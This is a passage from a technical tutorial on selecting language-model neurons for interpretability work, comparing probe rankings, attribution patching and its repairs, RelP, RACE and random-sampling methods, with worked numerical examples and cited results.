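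3. Reduce these to *k* neurons, by adaptive thresholding or by an optimal search. Adaptive thresholding trains a probe with L1 and L2 penalties, keeps the neurons with the largest absolute weights, retrains on those, and repeats with smaller and smaller sets. The optimal search starts from only the top 50 neurons by mean difference. It uses an algorithm that can rule out many sets without trying each one, and it stops when it has proved that no other set of *k* gives a lower loss, or after 60 seconds.
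4. Train a new probe on the *k* neurons and test it on held-out data.

The proof in step 3 covers only the 50 neurons kept for the search. Those 50 form 19,600 sets of three, out of about 92 billion in a pythia-1b layer of 8,192 neurons.

A better set can easily include neurons outside the 50. Suppose neuron A's activation is 1 for plural nouns and 0 for singular nouns, plus a lot of noise, and neuron B's activation is that same noise. B's mean is the same for both groups, so the pre-filter discards it. Yet A minus B equals 1 for every plural noun and 0 for every singular one, so a probe with both neurons would make no mistakes. The search would never test this pair, but it could still prove that its answer was optimal among the 50.

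The guarantee is even weaker for larger *k*, where the search often ran out of time before completing a proof. It also covers only the training loss at a particular penalty strength, and the set with the lowest training loss may not predict best on new data.

Gurnee and colleagues compared the rules on held-out data using the F1 score, which falls when a probe misses cases or raises false alarms. The table gives average scores over models and features, using the best layer for each.

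| Rule | F1 with 1 neuron | F1 with 8 neurons | Running time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.573 | 0.755 | 0.3 |
| Difference between means | 0.832 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| L1-penalised probe | 0.818 | 0.906 | 7.8 |
| Mutual information | 0.831 | 0.886 | 32.2 |
| Optimal search | 0.831 | 0.902 | 53.0 |

The difference between means did about as well as methods that were much slower, which is a good reason to try it first. But all the methods chose from neurons that had already passed the same mean-difference filter, so the comparison doesn't measure how much the filter worsened the results. An L1-penalised probe with access to all the neurons in a layer might have done better.

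The result also depends on which negative examples the researcher chooses. If a dataset for "politician" contains politicians' names and random tokens, a neuron that responds to any person's name will score well. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that identified the titles of scientific papers with an F1 above 0.95, although fewer than half of its activations were on titles. The rest were on section headings, which were too rare among the random negatives to affect the score.

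A neuron that repeats information from the others adds nothing to a sparse probe, so the selection can miss it. To find these redundant neurons too, Gurnee and colleagues suggest removing the chosen ones and running the selection again.

### A good probe can hide a bad ranking

Around 2020, researchers usually judged a ranking of neurons by giving its top neurons to the probe that had produced it and reporting the probe's accuracy. Antverg and Belinkov showed in 2021 that this does not separate the quality of the ranking from the quality of the probe.

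In multilingual BERT, a 2018 model, they tested 156 combinations of language, grammatical attribute and layer. For each combination, they ranked the 768 coordinates of the layer's output in three ways: by linear probe weights, by greedy Gaussian selection and by differences between means. They also reversed each ranking and added a random one, then tested all seven orderings with both a linear probe and a Gaussian probe.

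In almost half of the combinations, every ranking beat the random order, which beat every reversed ranking, as one would hope. In the others, one probe with a random or even a reversed ranking beat the other probe with its own best ranking. The better probe was sometimes the Gaussian one, helped by a tendency to memorise which label went with which word. In other cases it was the linear one, because few of the informative coordinates had a Gaussian distribution and the Gaussian probe modelled them badly.

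A fair comparison therefore keeps the probe fixed and changes only the ranking. When Antverg and Belinkov did this, the Gaussian ranking was best for small sets of neurons. Even the linear probe did better with the Gaussian ranking than with its own, until the sets grew larger. The ranking by differences between means usually did worse than the other two.

These models are old and small, so the best ranking for them may not be the best for a current model. But any study that reports only one probe's accuracy on the neurons that probe ranked highest has the same flaw in its method of comparison, whatever model it uses.

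### Encoded information and used information

The second pitfall is to assume that the model uses whatever a probe can predict. To test this, Antverg and Belinkov shifted the top-ranked coordinates towards the values typical of another label:

new value = old value + α × (mean for the new label − mean for the old label)

The multiplier α was 8 for the highest-ranked coordinate and fell towards zero further down the ranking. Success meant that the model produced the same word in a different form, such as "made" instead of "makes".

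The order of the rankings largely reversed. For Spanish number in the last layer, the mean-difference ranking reached a 40% success rate after changing 80 coordinates. The linear ranking reached 23% after changing 150 coordinates, and the Gaussian ranking reached 16% after changing 140. The pattern was similar for most attributes in multilingual BERT. In XLM-R, another multilingual model, the linear ranking did about as well as the mean-difference ranking.

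The test probably favours the mean-difference ranking, though. The intervention moves each coordinate in proportion to its difference in means, so a ranking based on that difference selects the coordinates that will move furthest. The experiment is good evidence that a ranking can predict well and still be a poor guide to interventions, but weaker evidence that differences in means are the best way to find what a model uses.

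Ablations of MLP neurons also show that a neuron can encode a feature without having much effect on the model's output. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that fire almost only on French text. Zeroing one such neuron raised the loss on French text by 8% in a 70-million-parameter model, but by only 0.2% in a 6.9-billion-parameter model. Zeroing single neurons that predicted a person's gender or occupation had very little effect on the model's answers about that person. They suggest that either the model had already worked out the fact elsewhere or other neurons could take over.

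Ablation results are therefore hard to interpret, whether the effect is large or absent. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) removed the direction that a probe had found, then trained a new probe on the altered activations. The new probe recovered the original accuracy in every case, so the information was still there, and neither a large drop in the model's performance nor the absence of one could show whether the model needed it. When Jiang removed such directions repeatedly and compared the damage with that from removing random subspaces of the same size, representations that had looked unimportant turned out to account for most of the model's performance on the task. Refitting is also a simple check for neurons. For example, after ablating 20 neurons that encode grammatical number, a researcher can train a new probe on the remaining neurons and test whether it still distinguishes singular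 from plural.

### What activation scores say about interventions

The same question has become pressing for learned features. Researchers often choose these features by their activations and then use them to steer a model, increasing or suppressing a feature to change the output. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, October 2026) gave a general reason why this can fail.

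Two features can always have the same activation even though the output depends only on the second. The first feature then predicts the output perfectly, but changing it alone does not affect the output. If the output depended only on the first feature instead, the recorded activations and outputs would be the same. No correlation, difference in means, probe weight or other score computed from those records can therefore show which feature the output depends on.

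Guo and colleagues prove a broader version of this, which doesn't depend on autoencoders. Across ordinary prompts, activations vary only in certain directions. If an intervention moves them in any other direction on average, the recorded activations can't determine the size or sign of its effect. Activations recorded on 400 prompts can vary in at most 399 directions, while a layer of Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons, so ablating a neuron will usually move the activations outside the directions the data cover. Gradients supply the missing information because they are computed from the model itself.

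Proving that a failure is possible does not show how often it happens, so Guo and colleagues tested features from GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B on tasks such as naming a country's capital. They ablated one feature at a time and checked whether the answer became more or less likely. Gradients correctly predicted the direction of this change in 91–97% of cases with a nonzero effect, while linear probes did so in 17–35%.

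The probes' figures are below 50% largely because each probe used only the last token. If a feature was active only earlier in the prompt, the probe predicted no change, which counted as an error. Averaging over positions let the probes detect most of these features, but the probes still overstated the size of the effects.

Guo and colleagues also chose sets of up to ten features by different rules and ablated each set on held-out prompts. In all 28 combinations of model and task, the sets chosen by gradients had a larger average effect than those chosen by correlation, a rank test or probe weights. In 24 of the 28, they also had a larger average effect than the sets chosen by differences between means. The test favors the gradient rule, which selects for the same effect that the test measures, and the researchers designed this comparison after seeing their main results. Even so, the margin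 over probe weights is large. In Gemma 2 9B, the gradient sets changed the log probability of the answer by 2.2 standard deviations on average, and the probe-weight sets changed it by 0.03.

Earlier steering experiments fit this result. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) describes a feature that was highly active on the word "primary". Amplifying it did not make the model write about that concept, and at high strength the model repeated "school". Choosing features by their effect on the output improved steering two- to threefold. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) likewise found, across several tasks and steering methods, that the features with the highest activation-based scores were not the best choice.

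### When such a ranking is enough

An encoding-based ranking is enough when prediction is the goal. A monitor that flags likely hallucinations needs neurons whose activations predict hallucinations on new data, whether or not the model uses those neurons. Ranking neurons by the difference between means is a sensible first choice, preferably after rescaling them. A penalised probe is better for finding several neurons that work well together, and entropy suits properties with many categories. In each case the researcher should test the selected neurons on held-out data and compare them with random neurons, using the same probe for both sets.

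Selecting neurons by what they encode can also serve as a pre-filter, if their effects are then tested. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) ranks learned features by how much more often they are active on task prompts than on neutral ones and keeps the top 300. It then sets each feature to a fixed strength and discards those that barely change the model's output. This removes features that encode the task without influencing the answer, but it cannot recover features that the first ranking wrongly excluded, so the cut-off should keep as many features as can be tested.

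Ranking neurons by what they encode is not enough to decide which neurons to edit, count how many a behaviour needs, or locate the layer where a computation happens. In the pretrained models Jiang tested, the layer where a variable was easiest to read always differed from the layer where deleting it did the most damage. If the behaviour has a measurable output, such as the probability of "are" relative to "is", gradients are a better starting point and take only seconds to compute for a model like Llama 3.1 8B. Encoding-based rankings remain useful for properties with no obvious output to measure, such as whether a passage comes from a patent.

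## Choosing neurons by their effect on the output

Guo and colleagues' tests favoured gradients, which estimate how the output would change if a neuron's activation changed. A selection rule of this kind ranks neurons by how much changing each one would change a chosen measure of the output, such as the log probability of "are" minus that of "is".

### From patching to a gradient

The quantity to estimate is the effect of activation patching. Take a clean prompt, "The keys to the cabinet", and a reference prompt, "The key to the cabinet". Let *a* be a node's activation on the clean prompt and *a*′ its activation on the reference prompt. Let *m* be the output measure on the clean prompt, treated as a function of this one activation. Then

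effect = *m*(*a*′) − *m*(*a*)

Attribution patching, which Kramár and colleagues credit to the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, replaces *m* with its first-order Taylor approximation, a straight line through the clean activation:

*m*(*a*′) ≈ *m*(*a*) + (*a*′ − *a*) × d*m*/d*a*

Subtracting *m*(*a*) from both sides gives

estimated effect = (*a*′ − *a*) × d*m*/d*a*

The two forward passes, one on each prompt, give *a* and *a*′ for every node. The backward pass on the clean prompt gives every derivative, because backpropagation computes the derivatives of a single output with respect to all earlier activations at once.

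Suppose a neuron's activation is 2.0 on the clean prompt and 0.5 on the reference prompt, and the derivative is 0.4. The estimated effect is −1.5 × 0.4 = −0.6. If the measure changes linearly with the activation over that range, the estimate is exact, and patching the neuron lowers the measure from 3.0 to 2.4.

Suppose another neuron acts only through a later attention head. The head's attention weight on "keys" is 1/(1 + e⁻²ᵃ), where *a* is the neuron's activation, and the head adds three times that weight to the measure. On the clean prompt, *a* is 3 and the weight is 0.998. On the reference prompt, *a* is 0 and the weight is 0.5. Patching therefore lowers the measure by 1.49. But the curve is almost flat at *a* = 3, with a derivative of 0.0148, so the estimated effect is −0.04, about 34 times too small. With the prompts swapped, the derivative is taken at *a* = 0, where the curve is steepest,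 and the estimate is 4.5, three times too large.

Kramár and colleagues take a neuron's activation after the nonlinearity, as in the definition used here. This choice does not affect patching, but the approximation works better because the output is closer to a linear function of the activation. They also note that the difference between two logits (the model's raw scores for tokens) may suit the approximation better than the log probability of one answer. However, the result then depends on which wrong answer is used for the comparison.

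Researchers who use many prompt pairs must also choose how to average the estimates. Kramár and colleagues average the absolute values, so a neuron with an effect of +1 on half the prompts and −1 on the other half scores 1. A signed average would give it 0, and it would be missed. A neuron that matters on only one prompt in a hundred gets a low score with either method. Kramár and colleagues found a few nodes like this, including some that responded only to a particular name.

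### Ranking first, then verifying

Nodes are verified in order of the absolute value of these estimates, largest first. This exposes nodes ranked too high but misses those wrongly ranked below the cutoff. If the neuron with the estimate of −0.04 ranks 5,000th and the budget covers 1,000 nodes, its effect will not be measured, and the verified results will not show that it was missed.

Kramár and colleagues tested the procedure on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. For neurons, they used a prompt about Barcelona and Spain paired with one about Beijing and China, a set of prompts that call for "a" or "an", and a pair of unrelated passages. They compared the procedure with methods that need no gradients, such as patching nodes in random order or patching whole blocks of nodes and then searching the blocks with the largest effects. Attribution patching found the most important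 nodes with fewer forward passes than any of these. It was only somewhat less effective on the unrelated passages, which is encouraging because they change far more of the model's activations than swapping one city for another, though the test used only one such pair.

The number of top-ranked neurons that need verifying depends heavily on the behaviour. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, compared estimates with exact patching for MLP neurons in Gemma 2 9B, which has 14,336 per layer. They counted how many top-ranked neurons they had to verify in each layer before the total error fell to 1% of the total effect. The count was 32 for subject-verb agreement, 2,416 for a task in which the model has to work out who received something, and 5,664 for completing facts. A cut-off tuned on subject-verb agreement could therefore be much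 too strict for other behaviours.

Those counts concern the sizes of all the effects in a layer. Finding the largest effects is easier. With 256 exact measurements per layer, the procedure identified the ten most important neurons almost perfectly.

Zhang, Zheng and Wang also improved the unverified estimates. Because many of the errors on a given prompt have the same sign, they patched a small sample of neurons drawn from the whole ranking, took the median error, and added it to the estimate for every neuron they had not patched. This lowered the average error in Gemma 2 9B by 17% to 26%, compared with spending the same running time on verification alone.

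The sample had to come from the whole ranking. Using the errors of the top-ranked neurons instead almost doubled the average error on two of the three tasks. This is selection bias, because the top-ranked neurons were unrepresentative even in how wrong their estimates were.

### Two causes of false negatives

Kramár and colleagues trace false negatives to two causes and propose a repair for each. They call attribution patching with both repairs AtP\*.

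The first cause is saturated attention, as in the example above. An attention head compares a query vector from the current token with key vectors from the tokens it can attend to, and the softmax function turns the results into weights that add up to 1. When one weight is already close to 1, a small change in a query or key barely alters it, so the gradient is close to zero. A large change may still alter the weight substantially.

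The repair computes the new attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for the rest of the model:

estimated effect = Σ (patched weight − clean weight) × d*m*/d(weight)

In the example, this gives (0.5 − 0.998) × 3 = −1.49, which is correct. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less computation than two forward passes. However, the repair changes the scores of queries and keys but not the scores of the neurons that feed into them. The neuron in the example would still score −0.04, although its influence on the head's query or key would now be visible.

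The second cause is cancellation between a neuron's direct effect on the output, through the residual stream, and its indirect effect, through changes in what later layers do. Suppose the direct effect is 2.0 and the indirect effect is −1.8, for a total of 0.2. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 11%, the estimated total is almost zero and the neuron falls to the bottom of the ranking.

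GradDrop addresses this problem by recomputing the gradients once for each layer, blocking the paths through that layer each time, and averaging the absolute values of the resulting estimates. If the indirect effect in the example runs through one later layer, blocking that layer leaves only the direct effect of 2.0. In a model with 36 layers, the averaged score would be 2.0 ÷ 35, or about 0.06. That is still too low, but the neuron no longer looks irrelevant. GradDrop needs up to one extra backward pass per layer, though reusing intermediate results roughly halves the added computation.

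In Pythia-12B, GradDrop greatly improved the ranks of the worst false negatives among neurons on the Barcelona prompt. Of the three that Kramár and colleagues single out, two had direct effects 5 and 12 times as large as their total effects, as one would expect from cancellation. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect paths.

The extra passes are not always worthwhile. Cancellation tends to depend on the prompt, so averaging over many prompts already reduces it. Kramár and colleagues recommend AtP\* for a single prompt pair and plain attribution patching for neurons over many pairs. Because AtP\* can miss nodes, they also patch random subsets of the remaining nodes to put a statistical bound on what it missed. Neither repair helps when other units compensate for a neuron's removal, because the neuron's measured effect really is small.

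### Spotting unreliable estimates

Zhang and Wang (2026) give a more general account of the errors in *When Attribution Patching Lies*. They found that most of the error comes from how the rest of the network responds to a patch. The curvature of the neuron's own nonlinearity had almost no correlation with the curvature of the whole network, and using it to correct the estimates made them far worse.

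Their test for an unreliable estimate uses the next term of the Taylor expansion:

second-order term = ½ (*a*′ − *a*)² × d²*m*/d*a*²

reliability score = | second-order term | ÷ | estimated effect |

Despite its name, a high reliability score indicates that the estimate may be unreliable. In the attention example, the second-order term is −0.13 and the score is 3.0, well above the threshold of 0.3 that Zhang and Wang use. Adding the term changes the estimate from −0.04 to −0.18, which is still far from the actual effect of −1.49.

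For attention heads and neurons in Pythia-410M, the threshold flagged 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half, but only 36% of the estimates it flagged were that far off. In GPT-2, one attention head had the seventh-largest true effect on a task but ranked 27th by attribution patching, so anyone verifying only the top 20 would have missed it. The score flagged this head, and the correction moved it up to 12th.

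The correction is less suited to selecting neurons. Zhang and Wang count two backward passes for each component, while patching the component takes one forward pass and gives the exact answer. The correction also reduced errors by only 2% to 7% for neurons taken after the nonlinearity, compared with 72% to 90% for attention heads. Zhang and Wang explain the small reduction by the model's near-linear response to these neurons. The reduction could also be small because the error lay in terms of higher order than the correction includes, as most of it does in the attention example. But the near-perfect recovery of the neurons with the largest effects in Gemma 2 9B supports their explanation, at least for those neurons.

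Results for one kind of model may not carry over to another. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared the two kinds of patching in two models that control robots and reported a correlation of only 0.09 for one of them, π₀.₅, which is indistinguishable from no correlation. It plots the effects by layer, though, and Kramár and colleagues had warned that gradients may work less well for large components than for neurons. Still, patching a few dozen nodes exactly and comparing the results with the estimates is a sensible check before ranking the neurons of an unfamiliar model.

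### Integrated gradients and RelP

One way to reduce the error is to measure the slope at several points. Integrated gradients moves the activation from its reference value to its clean value in steps and averages the derivatives along the way:

estimated effect = (*a*′ − *a*) × average of d*m*/d*a* between *a*′ and *a*

In the attention example, ten equally spaced steps change the estimate from −0.04 to −1.27, much closer to the true value of −1.49, but each step requires its own backward pass.

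RelP, short for relevance patching, needs only one. It runs the model normally but changes the rules for the backward pass, treating certain quantities as constants fixed at their values on the prompt:

- the attention weights
- the number by which each normalisation step divides
- the factor σ(*x*) in the activation function SiLU, which computes *x* × σ(*x*)

The SiLU rule shows why this can help. SiLU reaches its minimum of about −0.28 near *x* = −1.28. Its slope there is zero, so an ordinary gradient through it vanishes even though the output is not zero. Holding σ(*x*) constant gives a slope of 0.22, so the gradient no longer vanishes.

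A gated MLP also multiplies two values that both depend on the input. An ordinary gradient counts their product twice, once for each factor, so RelP halves the gradient. When the reference activation is zero, this keeps the total score the same from one layer to the next.

*RelP* (2025) compared the method with attribution patching on 100 prompts in each of eight models. The method's scores were closer than attribution patching's to the results of activation patching, especially for the residual stream and the outputs of whole MLP blocks. Arora and colleagues then applied the method to individual neurons.

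But because RelP holds the attention weights constant, it misses any effect a neuron has by changing where a later head attends. The neuron in the attention example affects the output only in this way, so RelP would give it a score of exactly zero, whereas attribution patching gives it a small nonzero score.

### A circuit of about 200 neurons

Verification measures neurons one at a time, but researchers usually want to know whether the chosen set accounts for the behaviour as a whole. Arora and colleagues judge a set by two measures. Both use mean ablation, and both compare the average output measure with its value when every candidate neuron is ablated:

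faithfulness = (*m*(only the set kept) − *m*(all ablated)) ÷ (*m*(full model) − *m*(all ablated))

completeness = (*m*(only the set ablated) − *m*(all ablated)) ÷ (*m*(full model) − *m*(all ablated))

A perfect set has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, so lower completeness is better. Suppose the gap between the right and wrong verb is 3.5 in the full model and 0.1 with every MLP neuron ablated. If keeping only the chosen neurons gives a gap of 3.3, their faithfulness is (3.3 − 0.1) ÷ (3.5 − 0.1) = 0.94. If ablating only those neurons leaves a gap of 0.4, their completeness is (0.4 − 0.1) ÷ (3.5 − 0.1) = 0.09.

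Faithfulness and completeness detect different errors. A set of neurons can be faithful but incomplete if neurons outside it can do the same job. It can also score well on completeness without being faithful, because removing one essential part may be enough to destroy the behaviour.

Arora and colleagues used RelP to find the set of about 200 neurons that preserved agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. For each sentence pattern, they ranked the neurons on 300 pairs of sentences and tested the top-ranked ones on 40 held-out pairs. Faithfulness and completeness were both nearly perfect on average. Integrated gradients needed more neurons to do as well and used ten backward passes, compared with one for RelP.

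The figure of 200 is the number of nodes, each a neuron at one token position, so the number of distinct neurons is smaller. Neuron 12056 of layer 19, for example, appears at three positions in the circuit for sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars". At the subject noun and the preposition after it, the highest-scoring neurons were mostly in the middle layers and responded to whether the noun was singular or plural. Just before the verb, they were mostly in the last few layers and related to the form of the verb.

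The held-out pairs follow the same templates as the first 300, so the result may not carry over to ordinary prose. Arora and colleagues partly address this by repeating the ranking without reference sentences, using zero as the reference activation. Neurons again formed small circuits, and RelP again needed fewer neurons than integrated gradients. The method can therefore be used where nobody can write a matching reference prompt, although the test sentences still came from the templates.

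The attention heads also stay in place throughout. High faithfulness therefore shows that the model doesn't need the other MLP neurons for these sentences when attention is intact, but not that the 200 neurons carry out agreement on their own.

It is less clear how much of the success is due to RelP itself, because the neuron-level experiment compared it with integrated gradients, not plain attribution patching. On a benchmark that uses attention heads and whole MLP blocks, RelP tied on average with a version of attribution patching that scores connections for Llama 3.1. Plain attribution patching might also have done well on the agreement task, since the output responds almost linearly to neuron activations taken after the nonlinearity.

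Arora and colleagues narrowed their other circuits further by hand. They removed 12 neurons that appeared in every dataset and at many token positions, because these seemed to carry no information specific to the task. Removing them makes the diagrams easier to read, but a neuron can be active everywhere and still be necessary.

### RACE: scores without gradients

All the methods so far need a particular output to measure. *RACE* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, August 2026) instead scores each neuron by how much it contributes to the output of its own MLP block, a quantity available during an ordinary forward pass. It also scores the channels of attention outputs.

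An MLP block's output is the sum of its neurons' contributions, *a*ⱼ*v*ⱼ. If *d* is a vector of length 1 pointing in the direction of that sum, the score of neuron *j* at one token position is

*e*ⱼ = *a*ⱼ (*v*ⱼ · *d*)

For example, if a block has four neurons that add (4, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 2) and (0, −2) to the residual stream, the total is (3, 0). So *d* points along the first axis, and the neurons' scores are 4, −1, 0 and 0. The scores add up to 3, the length of the block's output.

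RACE averages *e*ⱼ over all token positions in a set of texts, such as solutions to programming problems. It then subtracts a margin for uncertainty, which is larger when the contribution varies more or there are fewer observations. A neuron whose average is negative scores zero. High scores therefore go to neurons that contribute positively and steadily to the output of their own block.

The ranking favors steady neurons less as the data grow, because the margin reflects uncertainty about the average, which shrinks with more observations. Wang and colleagues had 98,560 token positions in their main programming experiment, so the margin is only about 0.5% of a neuron's standard deviation. A neuron that contributes in rare, large bursts can therefore still rank highly if its average is high enough.

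The example also shows the score's limits. The third and fourth neurons cancel each other and score zero, yet ablating either one would change the block's output by 2. The second neuron opposes the total and scores zero after averaging, even if it suppresses a wrong answer. A high score also does not show that later layers use the neuron's contribution.

Scores tend to be higher in later layers, so Wang and colleagues select the same number of neurons from every layer. The selection therefore can't be used to find out which layers matter most. They also discard neurons that rank highly on general text from Wikipedia. Without this filter, zeroing the top five MLP neurons for programming in each layer harmed the model's predictions of Wikipedia text more than its predictions of code.

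With the filter, they zeroed the top 1% of MLP neurons in each layer of Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba. Accuracy fell from 82% to 3% on the programming problems used for scoring, and from 84% to 1% on a second set of programming problems. Accuracy on a mathematics benchmark fell only from 94% to 85%, and scores on a general knowledge test did not fall. Zeroing neurons chosen by two gradient methods had less specific effects. With one method, the model kept about a quarter of its original programming accuracy, and with the other, its mathematics accuracy fell to 61%.

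Ranking neurons by average activation, a much simpler method, came closer to RACE than either gradient method did. It lowered the two programming scores to 11% and 12% and left the mathematics score at 89%. The comparison doesn't show that RACE would beat attribution patching with a reference prompt followed by verification, because neither gradient method used that procedure.

RACE needs much less computation than the gradient methods, but the size of the saving depends on the setting. For a text with 64 input tokens and 16 generated ones, RACE added 0.63 times the computation of the forward pass, while the gradient methods added about 144 times. Wang and colleagues summarise this as roughly a hundredth of the computation. Much of the difference is probably because the gradient methods need a separate backward pass for each generated token. When the behaviour being studied is the choice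 of a single token, such as "is" or "are", a gradient method needs only one backward pass, and RACE's advantage shrinks to a small factor.

RACE is more useful for behaviours that have no single answer token. Wang and colleagues used it to look for neurons involved in writing Python comprehensions, a compact way of building lists. On one benchmark, zeroing ten neurons per layer reduced the number of solutions that used a comprehension from 55 to 16. They report that the programs mostly still worked, but they checked only the solutions that still contained comprehensions. In some of their printed examples, the model dropped the loop and returned broken code, so the neurons may affect whether the model can write a correct loop as well as which style it chooses.

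### Comparing the methods

The costs below are for one prompt pair, or one text in the case of RACE, and exclude verification.

| Method | Cost | What it measures | What it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | One forward pass per node | The exact effect of changing one node | Neurons whose loss other units make up for |
| Attribution patching | Two forward passes and one backward pass | The change in activation times the slope on the clean prompt | Neurons that act through saturated attention or through paths that cancel |
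| Attribution patching with GradDrop | Up to one more backward pass per layer | The same, averaged over versions that each block one layer | Neurons that act through saturated attention |
| Integrated gradients | About ten backward passes | The change in activation times the average slope between the prompts | Effects that depend on sharp changes between steps |
| RelP | Two forward passes and one backward pass | The contribution to the output with attention weights held constant | Neurons that change where heads attend |
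| RACE | 0.63 times the forward computation in the Qwen3-4B test | The average contribution to the neuron's own block | Neurons that oppose or cancel others, or that matter only rarely |

For a behaviour with a clear answer token, attribution patching followed by verification is the natural starting point. RelP is worth running too, because it takes little extra compute and each method can miss nodes that the other finds. A researcher can then verify every node that ranks highly on either list. For the example of 100 prompt pairs on Llama 3.1 8B, verifying the top 1,000 nodes from each list would take at most 33 minutes, compared with 17 for one list. If the lists barely overlap, it is worth verifying more nodes from each.

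## Sampling neurons at random and bounding what was missed

Researchers can estimate how common a property is among all of a model's neurons, with a margin of error, by examining a random sample in which every neuron has the same known chance of being included. They cannot do this by verifying only the top of a ranking, because that provides no information about the neurons below the cut-off.

### What a random sample can estimate

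Suppose someone wants to know what share of the 458,752 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B have a clear meaning. They examine 400 at random and find that half of them do. The 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 400) = 0.049

so the true share is probably between 45% and 55%. The margin depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the size of the model, so 400 neurons from pythia-1b would give the same precision. Halving the margin takes four times as many neurons.

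Rare properties are harder to measure. If a share *s* of all neurons has some property, the chance that none of the 400 sampled neurons has it is (1 − *s*)⁴⁰⁰. This chance is 5% when *s* is about 0.75%, so a sample with no examples is still compatible with about 3,400 neurons having the property.

Random sampling is also a poor way to find a particular mechanism. A 1% sample of Llama 3.1 8B contains about 4,600 neurons but has only an 18% chance (1 − 0.99²⁰) of including at least one neuron from a 20-neuron mechanism. Raising that chance to 95% would take a sample of about 64,000 neurons. A 90% sample would have only a 12% chance of including all 20.

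*Sparse Transformer* (2026) uses random samples to compare two model designs, a purpose they suit. One design keeps only the largest MLP activations and sets the rest to zero, and the other is an ordinary model of the same width. For each of 100 random neurons, GPT-4o mini wrote a description and then used it to tell inputs that activated the neuron from inputs that did not. It was right 87% of the time for the sparse design and 67% for the ordinary one, a gap too large to attribute to chance in which neurons were sampled. The researchers also examined 20 random neurons of the sparse model by hand, and each responded to a specific concept, such as loud sounds. This result is encouraging, but it is still compatible with up to about 14% of the model's neurons having no such concept.

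Some quantities need only a very small sample. To correct attribution patching, Zhang, Zheng and Wang estimate the median error of a layer's neurons, and 32 or 64 neurons out of 14,336 gave most of the benefit. Their analysis explains why. With *n* sampled neurons, the sample median lies between the ½ − *t* and ½ + *t* quantiles of all the errors with a probability of at least

1 − 2 exp(−2*nt*²)

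For 64 neurons and a probability of 95%, this range runs from the 33rd to the 67th percentile, regardless of the layer's size. That is precise enough if the errors cluster closely around their median.

The same researchers also tried corrections based on a selected sample. They chose the attention heads with the largest estimated effects, measured those heads' errors on earlier prompts, and used the errors to correct each head's average effect on new prompts. This reduced the error by 75% to 79% on a fact-completion task. On a task about who received something, it raised the error by 52% in one of the two models, which they consider consistent with selection bias.

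### Sampling by layer

A simple random sample of 400 neurons contains 12 or 13 from each of Llama's 32 layers on average, but at least one layer will probably have only five or six. Layer-wise sampling avoids this by drawing a fixed number from every layer, as ADAG did with 128 per layer. Llama's layers are all the same size, so each neuron still has the same chance of selection, and the unweighted sample average estimates the average for the whole model.

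Layer-wise sampling makes the estimate more precise if layers differ. Suppose 90% of neurons have a property in half the layers and 10% have it in the others. With 400 neurons, layer-wise sampling reduces the margin of error from 4.9 to 2.9 percentage points, because chance no longer affects how many neurons come from each half. If the property is equally common in every layer, precision doesn't improve. Claims about a single layer require more neurons from that layer, since 128 give a margin of almost 9 points.

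Layers often differ. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) counts the neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that respond to particular languages and finds them concentrated in the early and late layers. Neighbouring layers can also differ greatly. Tang and colleagues' entropy rule selected 43 neurons in the first layer, then 2, 11 and 90 in the next three.

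These neurons are so rare that sampling equal numbers from each layer would not help much. A sample of 128 neurons from the fourth layer would contain, on average, less than one of the 90 there. A researcher could instead sample the early and late layers at ten times the rate of the middle ones. Any average for the whole model must then give each middle-layer neuron ten times the weight, or it will mostly reflect the layers the researcher expected to be interesting.

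### Patching random sets of nodes

Random sampling can also estimate the effect of every node without patching each one separately. The method, called subset sampling, is one of the alternatives that Kramár and colleagues compared with attribution patching. It works as follows:

1. Pick a prompt pair at random.
2. Go through all the nodes and put each one in a set with a small probability *p*, such as 1%.
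3. Patch every node in the set during a single forward pass, and record the change in the output.
4. Repeat many times with new sets.
5. For each node, compare the sets that contained it with the sets that did not:

estimated effect of node *n* = mean effect of sets with *n* − mean effect of sets without *n*

Every forward pass contributes to the estimate for every node, which saves computation. The method assumes additivity, meaning that the effect of patching a set of nodes is the sum of the effects of patching each node alone. Each of the other nodes is as likely to appear in sets that include *n* as in sets that don't, so under additivity their contributions cancel on average and leave only the effect of *n*.

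Suppose three nodes, A, B and C, have effects of 3, 1 and 0, and *p* is one half. Sets with A have a mean effect of 3.5, because half of them also contain B, and sets without A have a mean of 0.5. The difference is 3, which matches A's effect. If patching A and B together changed the output by 5 instead of 4, the mean for sets with A would rise to 4, and the estimate for A would become 3.5.

Kramár and colleagues prove that when nodes interact in pairs like this, the error equals *p* times the sum of the node's interactions with all other nodes. With *p* at 1%, the estimate for A would be 3.01. This favors a small *p*, and they found that values above 3% consistently did worse. But a 20-token prompt gives Llama 3.1 8B about 9.2 million neuron nodes, so even a 1% set contains about 92,000. Many tiny interactions could add up to a large error if most had the same sign.

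Noise is the other source of error. On a single prompt pair, if effects add up exactly, the standard error of each estimate is approximately

√(sum of all the squared effects ÷ number of forward passes)

Suppose 100 of the 9.2 million nodes have an effect of 0.1 each and the rest have none. After 10,000 passes the standard error is 0.01, so the estimates for the 100 nodes are about ten standard errors above zero. The largest of several million estimates that contain only noise would typically be a little over five standard errors above zero. So 10,000 passes are enough to distinguish the 100 nodes from the rest, while patching each node alone would take 9.2 million. With the same noise, finding effects half as large takes four times as many passes.

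*Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* (Shah, Ilyas and Mądry, 2024) provides evidence on how far additivity holds in practice, using a closely related method, mostly on image classifiers. The method ablates random sets of components and fits a linear regression that gives each component a score. The predicted effect of ablating a set is the sum of its components' scores. For a network with 22,720 filters, the predictions had a correlation of 0.65 with the true effects of ablating new random sets. The correlation was only 0.34 when the scores came from ablating each filter alone.

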